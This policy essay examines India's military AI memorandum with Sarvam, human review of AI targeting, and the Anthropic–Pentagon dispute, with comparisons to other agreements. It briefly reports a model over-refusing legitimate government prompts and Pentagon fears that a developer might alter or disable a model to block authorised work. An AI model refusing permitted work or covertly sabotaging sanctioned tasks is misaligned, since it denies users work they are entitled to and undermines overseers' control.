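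India has joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. IDSA suggests this may be because they impose the same ban on every country. India has also accepted all five CCW protocols, whose subjects include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It stayed out of the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines because of its border with Pakistan, and it also stayed out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India therefore seems likely to accept a duty that burdens every country about equally, and weapons reviews might be one.

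What counts as a weapon would matter a good deal for Sarvam's projects. A search engine for manuals isn't one, but a program that nominates targets could plausibly be a "means or method of warfare", since it affects whom soldiers attack. Shinghal's proposal to treat AI-enabled systems as weapon systems is consistent with that view. An article in The Cove describes a live academic debate over whether decision-support software needs a fresh legal review when its developer updates or replaces the model. The case for a fresh review is strong, at least for targeting tools, because a lawyer who approved one version of a model would know little about the errors the next version makes, such as how it mistakes tractors for launchers.

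### 120 nominations an hour

If a targeting system sends one officer 120 possible targets an hour to approve or reject, she has an average of 30 seconds for each. She is in the loop and no weapon fires without her approval, which satisfies the wording of Sarvam's release.

A proper check might take five minutes. She might spend a minute watching the video, a minute comparing the position with a map of schools and hospitals, half a minute finding out where friendly troops are, a minute and a half estimating the harm to anyone nearby, and a minute with a legal adviser. At that rate she could handle 12 nominations an hour. The system would need ten officers on duty at a time, and 30 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for breaks and leave.

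The average of 30 seconds also overstates the time she has at busy moments, because nominations arrive in bunches. If a drone passes over a town and 20 nominations appear within two minutes, she has six seconds for each.

Haste matters most when many nominations are wrong. In the earlier illustration with a single detector, only about 9 percent of alarms were correct. At that rate, about 11 of the 120 nominations each hour would be real targets and 109 would be false. If officers with five minutes per nomination approved 2 percent of the false ones, they would make about two mistakes an hour. A hurried officer who approved 20 percent would make about 22. Both error rates are invented for illustration.

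As an example of dangerous haste, an article in The Cove imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and spends 30 of them on legal advice. The remaining 60 seconds are three times as long as the 20 or so that officers reportedly spent approving each recommendation from Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the reporting and said its systems were there to help human analysts, not replace them.

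Most of the cheaper alternatives to hiring 30 officers move the decision somewhere else. HQ IDS could raise the score a detection needs until only 12 nominations an hour got through. The officer would then have five minutes for each, but the software would reject the other 108, including some real targets, without showing them to her. Or a commander could approve a whole category in advance, such as any rocket launcher in one valley until dawn. That would save time, but a person would then only set the goal instead of approving each strike.

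### The military case for speed

Air defence can leave people very little time to decide. If a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away and it travels at one kilometre a second, the defenders have a minute to identify it, choose an interceptor and fire. CENJOWS (2026) cites India's S-400 air defence system, which can track hundreds of targets, uses algorithms to rank the threats, and may have only seconds to react. If a person had to study each incoming missile, some would hit their targets before the defenders could fire.

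Officers ordering a strike also have limited time. A mobile launcher may fire and drive off within a few minutes, and if an officer spends those minutes checking the target, the launcher may kill people from its next position. Indian officers therefore have good reason to want a fast sensor-to-shooter loop.

The broader argument is that the faster side wins. It draws on the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which Mohan's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* treats as the start of the thinking that led to today's AI-based warfare. The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, argues that processing information fastest and acting precisely will matter more to victory than having the largest arsenal. Recent fighting has given the argument more weight. Pradhan's (2026) commentary on AI in the Iran war cites an American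 claim that 5,500 targets had been hit by 11 March 2026.

But a large military could carefully check that many targets, particularly buildings and bases, which don't move. At five minutes each, 5,500 reviews would take about 458 hours, or 38 officers working one 12-hour day. AI also saves time mostly before the final decision, in finding objects and combining reports. If software cut the whole process from an hour to ten minutes, adding five minutes of review would still leave it four times as fast as before.

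Speed is also less useful when the target is wrong. A mistaken strike wastes ammunition, shows the enemy where the guns are and may kill civilians. Between India and Pakistan, it could also start an escalation that neither government wanted. The case for speed is therefore very strong for shooting down missiles, fairly strong for hitting mobile launchers, and weak for most planned strikes. A single promise of "human oversight" covering all three will be either too strict for missile defence or too loose for planned strikes.

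### A commitment that someone could check

A commitment is checkable if an inspector who doesn't know the officers could tell whether they had kept it. The table gives one possible commitment of this kind for a targeting tool.

| Commitment | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| A written list shows what the software may decide, what it may recommend and what it must leave to a person | Compare the list with the software's settings |
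| Nothing fires if the officer fails to respond, except in named defensive uses | Run a trial in which the officer does nothing |
| One officer reviews no more than 12 nominations an hour | Read the times in the log |
| Officers can open the original images and reports, not only the fused picture | Count how often they do |
| A second officer approves strikes that are likely to harm civilians | Look for two names on the record |
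| Officers regularly receive a few false nominations planted by testers | Measure the share they reject |
| Testers repeat the main trials after every change of model | Match trial dates to model versions |

Several of these resemble proposals in The Cove's article, which calls for a second authority for high-risk strikes and a record of the model, its confidence score and the evidence officers used to verify the target. The article also suggests that legal advisers first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That question would be worth adding to any Indian version, because an officer who can't answer it is relying entirely on the software. Mohan, a retired Indian air vice marshal, has similarly proposed that India adopt binding two-step human authorisation and rules of engagement that limit AI targeting.

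The planted nominations may be the most useful item on the list. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. If officers approved 40 of 100 planted mistakes, HQ IDS would know its oversight was failing before a real mistake killed anyone. Testers would have to make sure a planted target could never reach a gun crew.

Sarvam could build the log, the timers and the requirement for a second approval, and a project contract could oblige it to. Only the services could commit the ten officers. They would need to pay for the posts and accept that the system runs more slowly when the posts are empty.

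HQ IDS could publish most of these terms without helping an enemy much. The exact review limit might be worth keeping secret, because an enemy who knew it could flood the system with decoys. For air defence, the rules would have to let the system fire without approval for each shot, but they could limit it to incoming missiles and drones in a stated area for a stated number of hours, and require an operator who can stop it.

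## How do other countries' agreements compare?

The armed forces would have to write most of those rules themselves, because the memorandum, as publicly described, gives Sarvam no say over how officers use its models. In the United States, Anthropic did have a say through its contract terms, and its dispute with the Pentagon over two of those terms was still in court in November 2026. France has an agreement much closer to India's, and Britain has one that also covers five years.

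### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin's order is probably the fullest public account of the relationship.

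The rules for military users were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They allowed analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It supplied a trained model, which the Pentagon or a contractor then ran. The company couldn't read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It probably wouldn't have known that an officer had broken the rules unless someone told it.

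A developer can also restrict a model through training, sometimes without meaning to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Sarvam also trained its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so Indian officers could run into the same problem even under a contract with no restrictions on use.

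### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain location records and photographs, then use a model to combine them into a profile of everyone at a protest.

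Ikigai Law traces the dispute to reports in January 2026 that American forces had used Claude in an operation in Venezuela, a use it says Anthropic's terms would prohibit. Lin's order describes an argument over an unnamed operation, possibly the same one. The Pentagon's memo described that use as clearly permitted, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to it.

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated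 it as a danger.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to switch. It made the formal designation on 3 March, under a law meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a national security system.

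Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote the four-page justification. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and accused the company of wanting to approve operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

That last complaint is partly reasonable, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage rules. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

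### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that barred the government from enforcing the president's order and also covered Hegseth's directive and the designation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. Lin wrote that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

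On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocked that designation, MeriTalk reported. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

But Anthropic lost its case in Washington, where a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft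 Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The two rulings can both be valid because they concern different laws, but the judges saw the risk very differently. Lin relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon is running it. Katsas's concern about Claude's design also covers a change made before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. HQ IDS would have the same problem with Sarvam or any other supplier.

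For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. In September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the company, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

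The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a fairly small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to Ikigai Law. The extracts OpenAI published from the agreement allow all lawful uses, but prohibit its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so the clause leaves much of the decision with the government.

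After subscribers cancelled and senior staff resigned, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, amended the contract to prohibit some surveillance. The full text isn't public, so it is hard to tell how far the amendment goes beyond existing law. If it bars only what the law already bars, it adds little beyond letting OpenAI claim a breach of contract.

OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called this software "safety theater". He runs a rival company that had just lost the work, which is a reason to give his judgement somewhat less weight. A supplier that runs the model itself can at least block some requests, which Anthropic couldn't do. Sarvam wouldn't be able to block requests on an air-gapped system either.

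### AI in the strikes on Iran

The dispute reached its peak as the United States was going to war with Iran. Fox News reported that the American military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" there and said humans made the final decisions. According to Ikigai Law, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said the tools had cut some targeting work from hours to seconds. The main system, Maven, runs on Palantir's platform and incorporated Claude. Mohan, the retired Indian air vice marshal, writes that Claude kept running inside Maven after the ban, which is consistent with the six months Hegseth had allowed for the switch.

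Mohan, citing outside researchers, says Maven produces 3,000 targeting options a day, or 125 an hour, which is close to the rate in the earlier illustration of a hurried officer. If each option took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 31 officers on eight-hour shifts. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many officers the American military assigned to this.

The worst reported case is an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Ikigai Law put the death toll at over 100 in April, and Mohan put it at more than 175 in May. Most of the dead were children. In April the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had contributed to the strike, but no finding appears to have been published.

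Mohan attributes the strike to outdated mapping data, but he relies on secondary accounts. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether AI played a part. If an old map showed the school as part of a military site, an analyst working by hand could have made the same mistake. Software could make such mistakes more common by producing targets faster than people can check the maps against recent images.

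Anthropic's limits might not have prevented the strike. They ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, which doesn't include strikes that an officer approves, even hurriedly. If Indians are mainly worried about hurried approvals, a similar promise from Sarvam wouldn't help much.

### France and Mistral

Mistral is probably the foreign company most like Sarvam. It is a young French developer that trains its own language models and publishes the parameters of many of them, including the one Sarvam adapted to make Sarvam-M. In January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all branches of the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies, such as the atomic energy commission, access to the company's models, software and services. The ministry's defence AI agency oversees the work, and the systems are to run on French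 infrastructure.

The French agreement is very similar to the one India announced, but its legal form is different. Under French procurement law, a framework agreement is already a contract, so a French naval staff should be able to order a translation tool under it, while an Indian naval staff would probably need a separate purchase to get the same tool from Sarvam.

France also put a specialist agency with its own engineers in charge. No public account names an Indian body responsible for testing and adapting Sarvam's models. The Defence AI Project Agency would be an obvious candidate because the 2019 order gave it some of the necessary authority.

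France still depends on foreign hardware. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, working with the French operator Orange, supplied the ministry's classified AI supercomputer near Paris.

The French ministry doesn't appear to have published a price or the full terms. Some of Mistral's models have an open licence that doesn't let it forbid any use. Whether it can forbid uses of its other models depends on the contract, so outsiders can't tell.

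### Britain and Palantir

Britain's five-year umbrella agreement with Palantir, the company that an Indian official wanted to copy, quickly led to a purchase. The Ministry of Defence announced the partnership in September 2025. The two would look for work worth up to £750 million over the five years, including AI for planning and targeting, and Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. About three months later, the ministry awarded Palantir a contract worth roughly £240 million without competitive bidding.

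India has announced neither a ceiling nor a contract. It is too early to conclude much from that, because barely six weeks have passed since the announcement and Palantir had already worked for the British ministry for years. The British case is also a warning about competition. Indian rivals such as CoRover and Neuralix would have good reason to object if Sarvam's memorandum led to a large contract that they couldn't bid for.

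The table puts the same questions to all five agreements.

| Agreement | Legal form | Value | Uses covered | Where the model runs | Who may forbid a use | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam and HQ IDS | Memorandum | Not announced | Operations, training and decision support | Unspecified "sovereign infrastructure" | Not stated | A company release and a military statement |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Two-year agreement | Up to $200 million | Most military work, apart from two uses | Systems run by the Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic, by contract only | A detailed court record |
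| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Contract | Not announced | All lawful uses, with added surveillance limits | The cloud | Mostly the government | Extracts |
| Mistral and France | Framework agreement | Not announced | Models, software and services for the whole ministry | French infrastructure | Not stated | An announcement |
| Palantir and Britain | Partnership, then a contract | Up to £750 million, of which about £240 million is under contract | Planning, decisions and targeting | Not stated | Not stated | An announcement and basic contract details |

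Anthropic's agreement is the best documented of the five, mainly because the company sued and emails and draft clauses became part of the court record. A company and a ministry that get along have little reason to publish them. The absence of known limits in the French and Indian agreements is therefore only weak evidence that no limits exist.

### Does India avoid the American dispute?

Ikigai Law argues that India has largely avoided the American problem because the state is the main funder and user of its military AI and also co-develops it. The firm accepts that ethical disagreements will remain, but thinks a private supplier is less likely to be in a position to refuse the state.

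The argument doesn't fit Sarvam's finances well. Private investors put $275 million into the company in its 2023 and 2026 rounds. Ikigai Law says the government covers all computing costs for companies building foundation models, while the government's press office puts the support at up to 25 percent. Even if the government covered everything, it would probably have contributed less than the private investors. Running 4,096 processors around the clock for a year at the world price of Rs 200 an hour each would cost about Rs 718 crore, or roughly $79 million, which is less than a third of the private investment.

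The claim about co-development is also doubtful. IANS reports that Sarvam designs, develops and deploys the applications. The armed forces would supply records and expertise, and some projects might well become joint, but Sarvam would do most of the engineering. Only the claim that the state would be the main user clearly holds.

Ikigai Law's conclusion may still be right, because Sarvam depends on the government in other ways. The government chose Sarvam to build a sovereign model, offers it cheap processors and uses its technology for Aadhaar. Anthropic risked losing billions of dollars in revenue when it refused the Pentagon. A company of Sarvam's size would find it much harder to take such a risk with its own government.

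This kind of dependence is also bad for the armed forces, because a supplier that can't easily refuse a request may be slow to admit that its model isn't ready for the job. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was partly about his own product's faults, which a military customer needs to know about.

During the five years, Sarvam might become more willing and more able to refuse if it won large foreign customers or if its engineers objected to targeting work.

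### What could Sarvam refuse?

The public accounts of the memorandum and of Chanakya's launch don't mention any use that Sarvam would forbid. Hindustan Times' summary of the military's statement doesn't either. Sarvam may have terms for its online service, but those wouldn't bind an army that runs a downloaded copy.

Sarvam gave up most of its control over the models it released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what they are used for. The Indian Army or the Pakistani Army could connect Sarvam 105B to a targeting system and retrain it to answer questions about explosives without telling anyone. Either army would have to keep the copyright notices if it passed copies on, and would get no warranty.

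The licence doesn't cover Sarvam's labour or any model it keeps private. If the Army wanted software that lets a drone attack vehicles without an officer's approval, and Sarvam declined to build it, the Army would still have the language model, which would be little help in recognising vehicles in drone video. Sarvam's power to refuse would therefore be greatest in target acquisition, where officers would need its engineers most.

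A project contract could remove that power by requiring Sarvam to support every lawful use, or preserve it by listing excluded uses. The two sides would do well to settle this before the first targeting project. The Pentagon had been using Claude for more than a year when it demanded new terms, and by 2026 it needed months to move its classified work to other models.

### Who should set the limits?

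The best argument for letting a company set limits is that it knows how its product fails. Crane makers set maximum loads, and nobody considers that interference in construction. Similarly, a developer that has seen its model mistake tractors for launchers can reasonably say that the model shouldn't fire without approval. A company's refusal can also be one of the few outside checks on a secret programme, because legislators and courts may not know it exists.

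The case for letting elected governments decide what the military may do with AI is that voters can remove them. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" making those decisions, and many people who dislike his treatment of Anthropic would agree with him. A company's rules can also change when its owner does, and a force with four suppliers might have to follow four sets of rules in the same battle.

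Amodei accepted in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended only a company's right to refuse to sell a product for certain purposes. Lin replied that either side can walk away from a deal, in which case the company keeps its limits and the Pentagon buys from someone else. This works fairly well in a country with several leading AI developers, but it would work less well in India if the three armed services had built everything on Sarvam's models.

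Anthropic's two limits should also be treated differently. The limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on a claim about reliability. Independent testers could check that claim, and the limit should lapse if the model becomes reliable enough. The limit on surveillance rested on a view of what the law should forbid, which a legislature is better placed to decide, though a company's refusal is still useful until the legislature acts.

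India still has few enforceable rules on military AI, so if the contract doesn't set limits either, they will depend on whichever commander is using the system. One fairly easy improvement would be for each project contract to list the conditions in which Sarvam's own tests show the model to be unreliable, such as heavy smoke or radio reports in Dogri. The services could still use the model in those conditions if a named officer authorised it in writing.
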